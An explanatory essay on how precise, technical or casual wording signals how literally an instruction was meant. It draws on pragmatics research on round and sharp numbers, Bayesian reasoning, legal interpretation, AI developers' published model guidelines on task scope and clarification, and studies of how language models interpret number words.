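# Precise, technical and casual wording as evidence of how literally an instruction was meant

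## The proposal and what "literally" can mean

Anyone who carries out another person's instruction, whether an employee, the executor of a will or an AI system, has to decide how closely to follow its words. People leave things out, round things off and make slips, so following the words rigidly sometimes produces a result nobody wanted, but guessing at the writer's wishes can lead the follower to do things nobody asked for. The follower's latitude is how far they may depart from the words to serve what the writer wants, and writers seldom state how much of it they mean to give. One idea is to infer it from the wording, taking exact, technical or carefully qualified wording as a sign that the writer wants literal execution, and casual wording as a sign that the writer is happy for the follower to work out the rest.

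A programmer might ask an AI coding assistant to "tidy up the imports", meaning the lines at the top of a Python file that load code from elsewhere, or to "remove unused imports from utils.py; change nothing else". If the assistant sorted the imports alphabetically, merged two duplicates and did the same in a neighbouring file, the programmer would probably be grateful after the first request. After the second, those changes would be a nuisance to find and undo.

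The proposal assumes that writers choose wording to fit what they want. Exact wording takes effort, since the writer has to look up the file name, pick the right term and think about what to exclude. So a writer who made that effort probably wanted the instruction carried out as written. No single paper seems to state the whole argument, but parts of it appear in linguistics, in legal practice and in the documents that AI developers publish, usually about one cue at a time.

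The step from effort to literal execution is the weak one, because a writer can have many reasons to be exact. A programmer may write "utils.py" only because the project has forty files, and would have to name the file even when giving the assistant latitude. "Unused imports" takes no effort to write, because it is the ordinary name for the thing. "Change nothing else" is better evidence of literal intent, since it has hardly any use except to restrict. Wording supports a literal reading when a writer who wanted to give latitude would have had little reason to use the same words.

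### Strict sense, strict scope and repair

"Literal execution" also covers three different demands. Strict sense means taking each word or number in its exact meaning, without rounding or loosening it. Strict scope means doing what the writer stated and nothing more. No repair means carrying out the instruction as written instead of correcting an apparent mistake in it.

These are easy to distinguish in the example. Suppose utils.py imports a module that no other line in the file mentions, but a second file, report.py, accesses that module through utils.py. The import is unused in the strict sense, since nothing else in utils.py refers to it, but deleting it would break report.py. The programmer almost certainly meant "not needed", so a follower who keeps the import reads one word loosely while staying within the stated task. If the follower also notices a misspelled comment on line 12, whether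 to fix it is purely a question of scope. If utils.py instead has no unused imports, while util.py, one letter shorter, has nine, switching to util.py would be a repair.

"Change nothing else" rules out fixing the comment about as clearly as English can. It is little help with report.py, and it gives no information about whether the programmer mistyped the file name. Other cues are just as selective:

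- A client who writes to a caterer "37 chairs, and whatever else you think the room needs" probably wants thirty-seven chairs exactly, and sets almost no limit on scope.
- "just the typos pls, dont touch anything else" is very casual and sets a strict scope.
- "Book room 4.12 for 31 June" has an exact room and an exact date, and the follower has to repair it or ask, because June has thirty days.

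The last two don't fit easily with the simple form of the proposal, in which wording falls on a single scale from casual to exact and latitude varies with it. In a more defensible version, we consider each cue separately and ask which of the demands it bears on.

### Less need for inference, or less permission

A precise instruction leaves less to infer almost by definition, since naming the file and the operation removes two guesses. The claim that precision also forbids inference is about what the writer wants done with whatever the instruction still leaves open, so it needs separate evidence. Both claims lead to the same behaviour if the writer foresaw every case, but they lead to different behaviour in a case like report.py, which the programmer never thought about. The fact that the instruction settled other questions is no obvious reason to think the programmer wants the follower to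 press on regardless here.

Extra detail can give the follower more latitude, contrary to the rule "the more precise, the more literal." "Remove unused imports from utils.py, because the nightly check fails on them" is longer and more exact than the same request without the reason. But a follower who knows from the reason what the job is for can leave alone an import that the check ignores, or mention that a second file is failing too.

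In his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation", the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how hearers get from words to meaning. He proposed that people in conversation assume each other to be cooperating, which means giving as much information as the purpose needs and no more, saying what they believe to be true, keeping to the point, and speaking clearly and briefly. When an utterance seems to fall short of this, the hearer looks for something the speaker could have meant that would make it cooperative. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way, without saying it, an implicature. One mark of an implicature is that the speaker can cancel it without contradiction.

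When a programmer writes "remove unused imports from utils.py", the follower infers that the other files should be left alone, because naming one file would be an odd way to ask for all of them. The programmer can cancel that inference by adding "and do the others too if there's time". If the instruction also said "change nothing else", the restriction would be explicit, and adding "and sort them too" would take back part of what the programmer had said. So when there is no explicit exclusion, a follower who does only the stated task is still relying on an inference about scope.

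The proposal is also a claim about implicature, of the kind that rests on manner of speaking. The writer used more careful wording than the task alone required, so the writer must have had a reason, which could be a wish for literal execution. It could also be habit, or doubt that the follower will find the right file. Grice's account doesn't tell the follower how to weigh these possibilities.

### How much a cue is worth

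Probability theory supplies the weighing. Let $L$ stand for "the writer wants literal execution" (in one particular respect, say strict scope), $F$ for "the writer wants to give latitude" in that respect, and $w$ for the wording. Then

$$\frac{P(L\mid w)}{P(F\mid w)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(w\mid L)}{P(w\mid F)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds the follower assigns, after reading the message, to the writer wanting literal execution. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which the follower would assign before reading it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable this wording is if the writer wants literal execution than if the writer wants latitude.

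Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Say one programmer in five who makes this kind of request wants strict scope, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Say that 60% of those programmers name the file, and so do 50% of the ones who would welcome more. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, and seeing a file name moves the probability of strict scope from 20% to about 23%. Now say that 30% of the strict-scope programmers add "change nothing else" and only 1% of the others do. The ratio is 30, and the probability goes to about 88%. A phrase that both kinds of writer use equally often has a ratio of 1 and is worth nothing, however precise it looks. (This is why copied wording is a problem, since pasted text may come out the same whatever the sender wants.)

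By the same numbers, casual wording may be much weaker evidence than exact wording. If "change nothing else" is missing, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, and the probability of strict scope falls only from 20% to 15%. The drop is small because most people who want strict scope don't write the phrase. If the phrase's presence is evidence for strict scope, its absence must be some evidence against it, but the two can differ greatly in strength.

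Multiplying the ratios of several cues would be a mistake, because the cues are not independent. A careful person names the file, uses the correct term and punctuates the sentence all out of one habit, which multiplying would count three times. The ratio also depends on who the writer expects will read the instruction. Someone who has had an assistant do more than they asked will add "change nothing else" to every instruction, while someone who expects a rigid assistant will spell out every step but still hope for help with the gaps. Even a good estimate of what the writer wants doesn't settle whether to act or ask, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

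### What AI developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells models to consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent" and the context (OpenAI, 2025), which leaves room to read individual words loosely. It is far stricter about scope. A model must not pursue goals on its own in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a peer, for example, the model may suggest how to handle it but may not message the peer itself. Once the user and model have agreed on the bounds of a task, the model must stay within them even when going outside them seems to be in the user's interest, though it may ask for wider bounds.

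OpenAI takes a middle position on repairing instructions. If the user seems to have forgotten a "not" or mistyped something, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. The advice is similar for underspecified instructions, which leave out a necessary detail. The model should give an answer that works under several readings, or make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask where appropriate. If it is acting in the world and the user's goals are unclear, it should limit irreversible harm.

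These rules for reading instructions don't make latitude depend on whether the user writes exactly or casually, and one of the worked examples goes against the proposal. A user asks the assistant to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional emails from the last six months. The wording is fairly exact, naming two operations and a time limit. OpenAI's approved response is to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. In another example, a user writes "Fix the memory leak in the image processing function" with automatic code changes switched on, and the approved response is to edit the code straight away. The difference seems to depend on how hard a mistake would be to undo and what the user has already authorised, and the exactness of the wording doesn't explain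 it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes form matter in one place, by distinguishing defaults such as tone, which a user can shift with hints, from defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, which only an explicit instruction can shift. This is the closest OpenAI's guidance comes to the proposal, but an explicit instruction isn't necessarily an exact one. The request "give me the totally one-sided version lol" is explicit but not exact, and a long, formal, technical question may contain no explicit request for a slant.

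On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values and put faithfulness to human intent at the base. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't address. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives one of the new examples. A model that helps someone compare job offers may draw on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

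The revised text also warns against too much latitude. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces a passage in which OpenAI faults a purely literal model for failing in exactly the cases its users did not anticipate. OpenAI objects at least as strongly to a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because that replaces the person's judgment with the model's. OpenAI recommends raising the overlooked consequence and letting the person choose.

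Two of the new examples that thezvi discusses concern wording. In one, a user casually asks for chicken pad Thai, telling the assistant to "just find a place" in the area and to go ahead if the meal costs less than $20. An old order confirmation shows that the user has a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI approves only of asking the user first. It marks as bad both ignoring the allergy and quietly adding an allergy note, though the assistant could add the note if casual wording left the decision to it. thezvi finds the example odd, since pad Thai normally comes with peanuts, but agrees with the broader point.

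The other example is more favourable to the proposal. A user has told the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. By thezvi's account, the assistant should check first if the user says "order me a lava cake", but should order it if the user says "order me a lava cake even though I told you not to". The added clause removes the most likely reason to hesitate, which is that the user forgot the earlier rule. Its likelihood ratio is high because of what it mentions, since the two requests are equally informal.

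Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists conversations, memories and "other contextual evidence" as evidence of intent under the new rules. The last category is broad enough to include how a user writes, but it doesn't establish that exact wording means less latitude. According to Infobae, OpenAI does let the user's language, culture and comments shape the style of the model's replies, but this doesn't determine how literally the model should take a request.

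Anthropic guides its Claude models with a written "constitution" of principles, an approach that CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares with OpenAI's. thezvi sees a widening contrast between the two, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. If that is right, a fixed rule that sets latitude by an instruction's wording would be even more out of place in Anthropic's document, and Claude would have to judge for itself how much the wording matters.

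Developers also publish advice on how to write for particular models, which may make exact wording weaker evidence that an instruction was meant literally. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes GPT-4.1, which came to ChatGPT in May 2025, as stronger than GPT-4o at "precise instruction following". By July 2026 the company had separate prompting guides for eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026). A user who believes that a model interprets instructions literally has a reason to write exactly for that model, even when they would welcome some initiative. The more users do this, the closer the likelihood ratio of exact wording comes to 1.

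## Exact numbers and round numbers

Researchers have studied numbers more than any other kind of precise wording, partly because the experiments are easy to set up. A researcher can change "100" to "103", leave the rest of the sentence alone and ask people what the speaker meant. A number is round if it sits at a landmark of the counting system, as 20, 50 and 100 do for people who count in tens, and sharp if it doesn't. If exact wording is a sign that the writer wants the strict sense, people should interpret sharp numbers more strictly than round ones.

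If a friend says she waited 30 minutes for a table at a restaurant, the listener assumes she waited roughly half an hour, but if she says 32 minutes, the listener assumes exactly 32 (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014, *Nonliteral understanding of number words*). This effect is usually called a pragmatic halo, after the linguist Peter Lasersohn's 1999 paper "Pragmatic halos". The halo is the range of near-enough values that an expression can cover in loose use, which is several minutes for "30 minutes" and hardly any for "32 minutes". Franke (2018), in *Non-literal interpretation of number words*, describes it as "allowable imprecision in the use of precise expressions".

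### Why round numbers read as approximate

*Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, by the linguist Krifka, opens with a road sign near Zurich airport that warns drivers of a stop sign 103 metres ahead. Visitors find the number absurdly precise, but nobody would find 100 metres odd. Krifka had earlier explained this by proposing that people prefer simple expressions to complex ones and approximate meanings to precise ones. He came to doubt the second preference because someone who offers a car for 1,000 euros will not take less from a buyer who argues that people usually mean numbers approximately.

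His revised account needs only the preference for simple expressions, which matters only when the speaker has a choice. A speaker reporting exactly 39 has to say "thirty-nine", but one who means "somewhere around 39" could use any of several numbers and will pick the simplest, "forty".

The hearer can then infer from the number how exactly the speaker meant it. Suppose the value is a whole number from 1 to 100, all equally probable, and the speaker is as likely to be speaking loosely (to within a tenth) as exactly. "Thirty-eight" rules out loose speech, because a loose speaker would have said "forty". An exact speaker says "forty" for one value only, while a loose speaker says it for anything from 36 to 44. Krifka puts these chances at 0.01 and 0.08, so "forty" is about eight times as probable from a loose speaker as from an exact one. In practice, a loose speaker will sometimes say "thirty-eight".

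Shortness can't be the whole explanation, since 100 and 103 have the same number of digits on a road sign. "Forty-five minutes" is longer than "forty minutes" but sounds less exact, because people divide hours into quarters. "Twenty-four hours" is looser than "twenty-three", and a child of "eighteen months" may be a few weeks older or younger, while "twenty months" sounds like an exact count. Krifka concludes that the hearer looks for the coarsest scale that includes the number. For forty-five, that scale is quarter-hours, so it covers everything from 38 to 52 minutes. For forty, the scale has five-minute steps, so it covers a narrower range.

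Someone following an instruction can't tell whether a number is meant exactly without knowing which scale the writer had in mind. Programmers often work in powers of two, so 1,024 may be a round number to them. A programmer's request to shrink some images to "1024 pixels" could be as loose as another person's "about a thousand".

### The Rational Speech Act model

Krifka's hearer mostly reaches all-or-nothing conclusions. Rational Speech Act models, a family of mathematical models of conversation, use probabilities instead. They describe a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener who takes everything literally. Kao and colleagues built a version for prices. A friend asks someone who has bought an electric kettle, a watch or a laptop whether it was expensive, and the buyer answers "It cost $u$ dollars". The real price is $s$, and the buyer's feeling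 about it, $a$, is 1 if the buyer thinks the price was too high and 0 otherwise. Both $u$ and $s$ come from the same ten values: 50, 51, 500, 501, 1,000, 1,001, 5,000, 5,001, 10,000 and 10,001.

The literal listener $L_0$ believes the number as stated:

$$L_0(s,a\mid u)=\begin{cases}P_A(a\mid s) & \text{if } s=u\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$P_A(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a buyer has feeling $a$ about a price of $s$. If this listener hears that a kettle cost $10,000, it concludes that the kettle did cost that much and that the buyer almost certainly thinks the price was too high.

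The speaker $S_1$ has a goal $g$, which specifies whether they want to convey the price, the feeling or both, and whether the price matters exactly or only to the nearest ten.

$$S_1(u\mid s,a,g)\propto e^{-C(u)}\times L_0\big(g(s,a)\mid u\big)$$

Here $g(s,a)$ is the part of the truth that matters for the speaker's goal, such as the price to the nearest ten. The last factor is the probability that the literal listener gets that part right on hearing $u$, regardless of whether the listener gets the rest right. $C(u)$ is the penalty for saying $u$, which is higher for exact numbers, so the speaker avoids them unless they help.

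The pragmatic listener $L_1$ hears $u$ and works out which prices, feelings and goals could have led the speaker to say it:

$$L_1(s,a\mid u)\propto\sum_g P_S(s)\,P_A(a\mid s)\,P_G(g)\,S_1(u\mid s,a,g)$$

$P_S(s)$ is how common the price is for that kind of item, and $P_G(g)$ is how common the goal is. Kao and colleagues treated all goals as equally common.

A simplified case shows where the halo comes from. Suppose that only the prices 50 and 51 exist and are equally common, that feelings don't matter, and that the speaker is as likely to want to be exact as approximate. The utterance cost is 1 for "50" and 3.4 for "51", the values Kao and colleagues settled on for round and sharp numbers. An exact speaker always states the true price. An approximate speaker can use either number, so the choice depends only on cost. This speaker says "50" with probability $1/(1+e^{-2.4})$, or about 0.92,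 and "51" with probability 0.08.

When the listener hears "51", a true price of 51 gets a weight of $1+0.08$ and a true price of 50 gets 0.08, so the listener is 93% sure of 51. When the listener hears "50", the weights are $1+0.92$ for 50 and 0.92 for 51, so the listener is only 68% sure of 50. The listener interprets the round number more loosely even though the model has no rule about round numbers, only a penalty and some doubt about the goal. In both cases the stated number is still the best guess.

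Exaggeration works in a similar way. A buyer who only wants to convey that the kettle was too expensive doesn't care which price the friend believes, and "$10,000" expresses the feeling very well. The pragmatic listener knows that kettles don't cost $10,000, and infers that the price was lower and that the buyer is annoyed.

To compare the model with people, Kao and colleagues recruited 120 participants online to read such exchanges and rate how likely each of ten prices was. Participants favoured the stated price over nearby prices more strongly when it was a sharp number rather than a round one. They were also more likely to interpret the stated price as an exaggeration when it was less plausible for the item. The correlation between the model's probabilities and people's ratings was 0.968 across all combinations of stated and possible price.

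That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because Kao and colleagues tuned two of its parameters to the same ratings (the beliefs about normal prices and feelings came from separate groups of 30 people). The extra effort of saying a sharp number is also hard to estimate. Any ratio of sharp to round effort between 1.1 and 3.7 gave nearly as good an overall fit, and they chose 3.4 because it best matched the size of the halo. The results of removing parts of the model are more convincing. Without uncertainty about the speaker's goals, the model interprets "$1,000" for a kettle literally. If all numbers take equal effort to say, it doesn't reproduce the difference between round and sharp numbers. If it treats all prices as equally common, it can't distinguish kettles from laptops.

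### Do listeners really reason this way?

Krifka and Kao et al. both describe a hearer who asks why the speaker chose this number over another. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, tested whether people do this. In one experiment, 420 American English speakers read a statement such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" and then the real number, and judged whether the statement was a reasonable description. When the statement was off by three, the odds of acceptance in the fitted model were about 12 times as high for round numbers as for sharp ones, though the uncertainty runs from about 3 to more than 40. Participants also accepted round numbers more readily when the statement was off by seven, so people do know that speakers round.

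In the next experiment, Katzir and Ariel asked 236 people what the speaker had said. For example, if John says there are 30 marbles, are there 27–33 marbles according to what John said? Participants agreed only about 10% of the time, and agreement was barely higher for round numbers than for sharp ones. People who took "30" as approximate might still have rejected that particular range, and the training questions might have taught them to reject ranges. Katzir and Ariel therefore repeated the experiment with 234 people, dropping the training and replacing the range with the phrase "close to 30". Agreement rose to 37%, but still showed no credible difference between round and sharp numbers. They conclude that people know speakers round but don't use this knowledge when interpreting a number, unless somebody prompts them to think about it.

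Both sets of results can be right, because the researchers asked different questions. Kao and colleagues asked what the kettle probably cost, and Katzir and Ariel asked what the speaker had claimed. Someone can think that John said 30 and also that the bowl may well hold 33. The settings differed too. Katzir and Ariel used counts of objects and gave no hint of why anyone wanted to know. They also deliberately left out cues about the speaker, such as whether the person is pedantic or laid-back, which can affect how much rounding listeners tolerate. In Kao and colleagues' experiment, the buyer was answering a friend's question about an expensive purchase.

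The marbles experiment about reasonable descriptions is probably the closest to the situation of someone carrying out an instruction. A writer who has produced 487 words needs to know whether the editor would accept them as "500 words", which the editor's literal words don't settle. But participants in all these experiments interpreted reports, and instructions may work differently.

### From reports to instructions

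Suppose an editor asks a writer for a text of "500 words", or else for one of "487 words". The following numbers are invented. One editor in five needs an exact length, so the prior probability of an exact need is 0.2. Editors who need an exact length ask for 500 words with probability 0.3 and for 487 with probability 0.01. Editors who need only an approximate length ask for 500 with probability 0.9 and for 487 with probability 0.001. Then

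$$P(\text{exact}\mid 500)=\frac{0.2\times 0.3}{0.2\times 0.3+0.8\times 0.9}\approx 0.08$$

$$P(\text{exact}\mid 487)=\frac{0.2\times 0.01}{0.2\times 0.01+0.8\times 0.001}\approx 0.71$$

The likelihood ratio is one third for "500 words" and 10 for "487 words". A request for 487 words is rare even among editors who need an exact length, but it is evidence of that need because it is ten times rarer among other editors. The writer still can't be certain, because few editors need an exact length. Of the editors who ask for 487 words, 29% would be happy with 500, perhaps because 487 was just the length of last month's column.

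If an application form says "500 words" next to the box for a personal statement, the limit is almost certainly exact. The form may cut the text off after the 500th word, or the person who processes it may reject anything longer. Someone who assumes that round numbers are approximate and writes 530 words would be making a bad mistake.

The assumption that people with an exact need seldom use round numbers is reasonable for reports, but not for limits. A speaker reporting a wait in a restaurant doesn't choose its length, and few waits last exactly 30 minutes, so a speaker who cares about the exact figure will usually have to give a number that isn't round. Someone who sets a limit can choose any number, and often chooses a round one because it is easy to remember. Suppose that nine in ten limits on forms are exact, and that the people who set them choose a round number 90% of the time whether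 or not they mean it exactly (again, invented figures). The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability of an exact need is 0.9 both before and after the applicant reads the number. The applicant can infer that the limit is probably exact because it is on a form, but the roundness of 500 is not evidence either way.

Krifka allows for such cases. Besides the car for 1,000 euros, he mentions an arithmetic lesson, where a pupil who gives the sum of 13 and 26 as "forty" is wrong. Cummins (2019), in *Some contexts requiring precise number meanings*, accepts that "100 people attended" can be true if 98 or 102 came, but this tolerance has limits, as the title indicates. Katzir and Ariel cite an experiment in which people who knew the exact time of a car accident rounded it more often when talking to a neighbour than when giving a witness statement at a police station.

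People choose many of the numbers in instructions, such as budgets, deadlines, age limits and page counts. The $20 limit in OpenAI's pad Thai example is round, but there is no reason to think the user would be happy to pay $23. A round number is therefore weaker evidence of flexibility in an instruction than of approximation in a report. An exact number may be stronger evidence that precision matters when it appears in an instruction, because someone who could have chosen any number but wrote 487 probably got it from a real constraint, such as the space left on a page.

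A limit can also be strict in one direction only. A 500-word limit on an application allows 460 words but not 503. An editor with a 487-word gap to fill might object to both lengths. A number can set a maximum, a minimum or a target, and the person following the instruction has to know which before deciding whether the number is exact or approximate.

### How language models read numbers

In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, on the kettle, watch and laptop questions. They kept the wording as close as they could to the original experiment. Each prompt described the purchase and the buyer's answer, then asked for the probability of one particular price. They averaged ten responses to each question.

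The models' answers were generally more literal than people's. Only Claude consistently became more likely to treat a price as an exaggeration as the price rose, and it came closest to people for kettles. The models also reversed the halo effect, strongly favouring the exact value for round numbers, whereas people had favoured it slightly more for sharp ones. My guess is that the models had mostly learned that $50 is a more common price than $51, which would make them more likely to interpret "51" as 50 than the reverse.

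Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the problem to how the models reasoned with information about prices and feelings, not to a lack of that information. When the researchers asked the models directly what kettles cost and which prices annoy people, the answers correlated with people's at between 0.78 and 0.97. When they put each model's own estimates of prices and feelings into the Rational Speech Act formulas, the results correlated with human judgments at above 0.9. Part of the second correlation comes from the formulas, which already contain the step that the models seemed to miss, and from two parameters that the researchers again fitted to human data.

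As a remedy, they added a worked example to the prompt about a toaster that supposedly cost $1,000. One version covered both the buyer's possible goals and the usual price of toasters, while others covered only one of these. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
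| Goals and usual prices | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Usual prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Reminding the models to consider normal prices helped most, and adding the goals made the result worse. This doesn't fit very well with the idea that the models needed to learn the listener's whole chain of reasoning. However, the examples differ in more than whether they include the goals. As printed, the example about usual prices ends with the probability of a particular price, which is what the test questions asked for, while the combined example ends with the probability that the buyer found the toaster expensive. Some of the gain may come from showing the model the kind of answer the test questions asked for.

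Newer models have done somewhat better, but they still differ from people. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 published psychology experiments into a common format and gave them to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. It included the number-word experiment and repeated it with 30 new human participants. The new participants' average answers matched those of the original participants with an $R^2$ (squared correlation) of 0.79. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average score on text experiments, the figure was 0.39. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62, compared with 0.37 for Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different prompts.

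In one item that Wu and colleagues describe in detail, Fred has bought a new laptop, and when a friend asks whether it was expensive, he says "It cost $51." The original participants spread their ratings over $50, $51, $500, $501, $1,000 and $1,001, and put only about 19% on the literal $51. Gemini put 100% on $51 in every run, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% there on average. Claude Opus 4.7 put 90–95% on $51 in five of ten runs and rated all ten prices equally in the other five. One explanation the models gave was that Fred's explicit statement of the price signals a precise, literal value. This applies the simple form of the proposal about wording to a price that few people find believable.

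Wu and colleagues picked this item because the models and people disagreed so strongly about it, so it overstates the usual gap. Participants rated ten prices separately and the researchers rescaled the ratings to add up to 100%, so a person who rated every price equally would have put 10% on $51. The 19% therefore means that people were, on average, far from sure that Fred had paid $51, not that 19% of them believed him, while Gemini's answers showed no doubt.

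### Sharp numbers with implausible values

People doubt Fred's "$51" because what they know about laptop prices outweighs the precision of the number. The pragmatic halo doesn't explain this doubt, because $500 is too far from $51 to count as an approximation. Fred may be joking, he may have left off a digit, or he may mean only that the laptop was cheap. The Rational Speech Act model can represent the last case as exaggeration in reverse, since "$51" conveys that Fred didn't pay too much, whatever the real price was. It can't represent a missing digit, because it has no term for slips in speech or typing.

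The same thing can happen with an instruction. Suppose an editor asks for an abstract of "4,870 words". Such a precise number suggests that the editor wants an exact length, but abstracts are almost never that long. To use invented figures, say that one request in 1,000 is meant to be for 487 words, one in ten million is meant to be for 4,870, and one number in 500 gets a stray zero at the end. The chance that the editor wanted 487 and mistyped it is then two in a million, while the chance that the editor wanted 4,870 is one in ten million, so a typo is 20 times as likely as the literal reading.

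If the editor had asked for a report instead of an abstract, and reports of 4,870 words were as common as reports of 487, the literal reading would be about 500 times as probable as a slip. The number is equally exact in both requests. Its exactness is evidence of how strictly to follow it, but the follower has to judge whether it needs correcting by how plausible the value is. A writer who decides that the editor meant a 487-word abstract still has good reason to deliver 487 words rather than round up to 500.

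## Qualifications, exclusions and words such as "exactly"

An editor who asks for "500 words" may want roughly 500 or may be unable to use 503. Adding "exactly" usually makes the stricter meaning clear. "Precisely", "only" and "verbatim" tighten a reading in similar ways, while "about", "roughly" and "or so" loosen it.

### Words that tighten

Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, treats "Mary arrived at three o'clock" as strictly false if she arrived fifteen seconds later, so adding "exactly" doesn't change when the sentence is true. Instead, "exactly" narrows the pragmatic halo around "three o'clock", reducing the slack, or looseness, that hearers accept. Lasersohn calls words that control slack, such as "exactly", "all" and "perfectly", slack regulators.

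Words such as "exactly", "only" and "verbatim" each make one part of an instruction stricter. "Exactly 500 words" makes the number strict but doesn't indicate whether the writer may add a headline. "Only" restricts scope, though in writing it can be unclear what it applies to. "Only fix the typos in chapter 2" could mean that other problems in the chapter should be left alone, or that typos in other chapters should be. "Verbatim" is unusual because it also rules out corrections, so a typist copying a letter verbatim should keep its spelling mistakes.

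Tighteners such as "exactly" are stronger evidence than sharp numbers because they have fewer other uses. An editor might ask for 487 words because last month's column was that long, but has little reason to write "exactly" except to rule out near misses. In the invented example from the previous section, about 8% of the editors who asked for 500 words needed an exact length. Suppose 20% of those editors add "exactly" and 0.5% of the others add it out of habit. The likelihood ratio is then 40, compared with 10 for "487 words", and the probability that an editor needs an exact length rises from 8% to about 77%.

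Even "exactly" leaves some slack. Sapir and Woodnutt suggest that "That whale is exactly 3 meters long" might convey a length between 2.99 and 3.01 metres. Context can also remove slack without any special word. "The townspeople are asleep" is acceptable when a few insomniacs are up, but "The subjects are asleep" allows no exceptions in Lasersohn's imagined sleep experiment, which a single waking subject would ruin.

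### When "literally" is only emphasis

"Literally" is a less reliable sign of a strict instruction than its meaning suggests because, according to Israel (2002), people have used it for emphasis since the late nineteenth century. Busetta and Nigrelli (2025) counted 327 uses in 23 episodes of a podcast hosted by five Americans aged 15 to 24. In "I literally can't wait", the word only adds emphasis. In "I literally just play the drums", it means something like "simply". A request to "literally just change the title" probably sets a strict scope, but mainly because of the word "just".

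An American court considered the meaning of "literally" after the television host Rachel Maddow said in 2019 that One America News Network "really literally is paid Russian propaganda". The network's owner sued for defamation, and a linguist argued on its behalf that Maddow uses "literally" to mean "in fact". In the order reproduced in the blog post *"Literally" legality*, the judge cites two conflicting dictionary definitions and then considers the surrounding words. The judge dismissed the case. Justia's *Herring Networks, Inc. v. Maddow* (2021) reports that the appeal court agreed, calling the statement an obvious exaggeration.

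The case shows that a word meant to make a statement more exact can lose its force through overuse. It isn't a neutral test of "literally", though, because American law protects opinions when the speaker has laid out the facts behind them, as Maddow had. *Literally does not always mean literally* describes a common view that the emphatic use belongs only in informal settings, so "literally" should be better evidence of literal meaning in a contract than in a text message.

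### Words that loosen

"About" and "roughly" carry information. *Explaining vague language* (2024) considers a speaker who has to report how many people attended an event. Attendance is a multiple of ten from 0 to 80, and the listener initially thinks every value is equally likely. The speaker can rule out 0 and 80 and thinks 40 is the most likely. "Between 10 and 70" would be true, but "around 40" would also convey her best guess.

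A simple calculation shows how. Suppose the listener thinks "around 40" could allow a margin of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 on either side, all equally probable. Every margin includes 40 itself, four of the five include 30, and only the widest includes 0. The probability of an attendance of $k$ is then

$$P(k\mid\text{around }40)=\frac{5-|k-40|/10}{25}$$

That gives a probability of 20% for 40 and 8% for 10, whereas "between 10 and 70" gives about 14% for every value in the range. But the listener still puts 4% each on 0 and 80, which the speaker had ruled out. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) argues more generally that vague words can let speakers be both truthful and informative when they can't rule anything out.

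An instruction to write "about 500 words" sets 500 as the target, while "450 to 550 words" makes any length in that range equally acceptable. A writer who delivers 450 words for "about 500" may be within the allowed range, but should have a reason for not getting closer to 500.

Words such as "slightly" give a direction but not an amount, so the follower has to choose the amount. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) measured how a language model turned such words into numerical actions. The model's starting context explained roughly ten times as much of the variation as the choice of word. That may be sensible, since a slight change to a large budget is a large sum, but carefully choosing "slightly" over "somewhat" may then have little effect on the result.

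### The argument from careful qualification

An instruction can also seem strict because the writer has listed conditions and exceptions. The argument for a literal reading then goes like this:

1. The writer listed conditions.
2. A writer who lists conditions has thought about scope.
3. So the writer left out on purpose whatever the list doesn't mention.

Courts use a similar rule, the canon *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, under which naming some things implies excluding others. If a statute exempts bicycles and scooters from a parking charge, a court may infer that the legislature meant to charge motorcycles.

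The argument can fail because what looks like a condition may be an example, or a reassurance to someone who will read the instruction. Gluck and Bressman (2013), who interviewed 137 staff members of the US Congress about how they draft statutes, heard of a bill covering "medical service providers". Its drafters had to add "hospitals", which the phrase already covered, to satisfy interested parties. A court that assumes every word adds something might conclude that "medical service providers" elsewhere in the statute excludes hospitals, the opposite of what the drafters wanted. Other staff members said they deliberately repeat themselves to be sure of covering everything.

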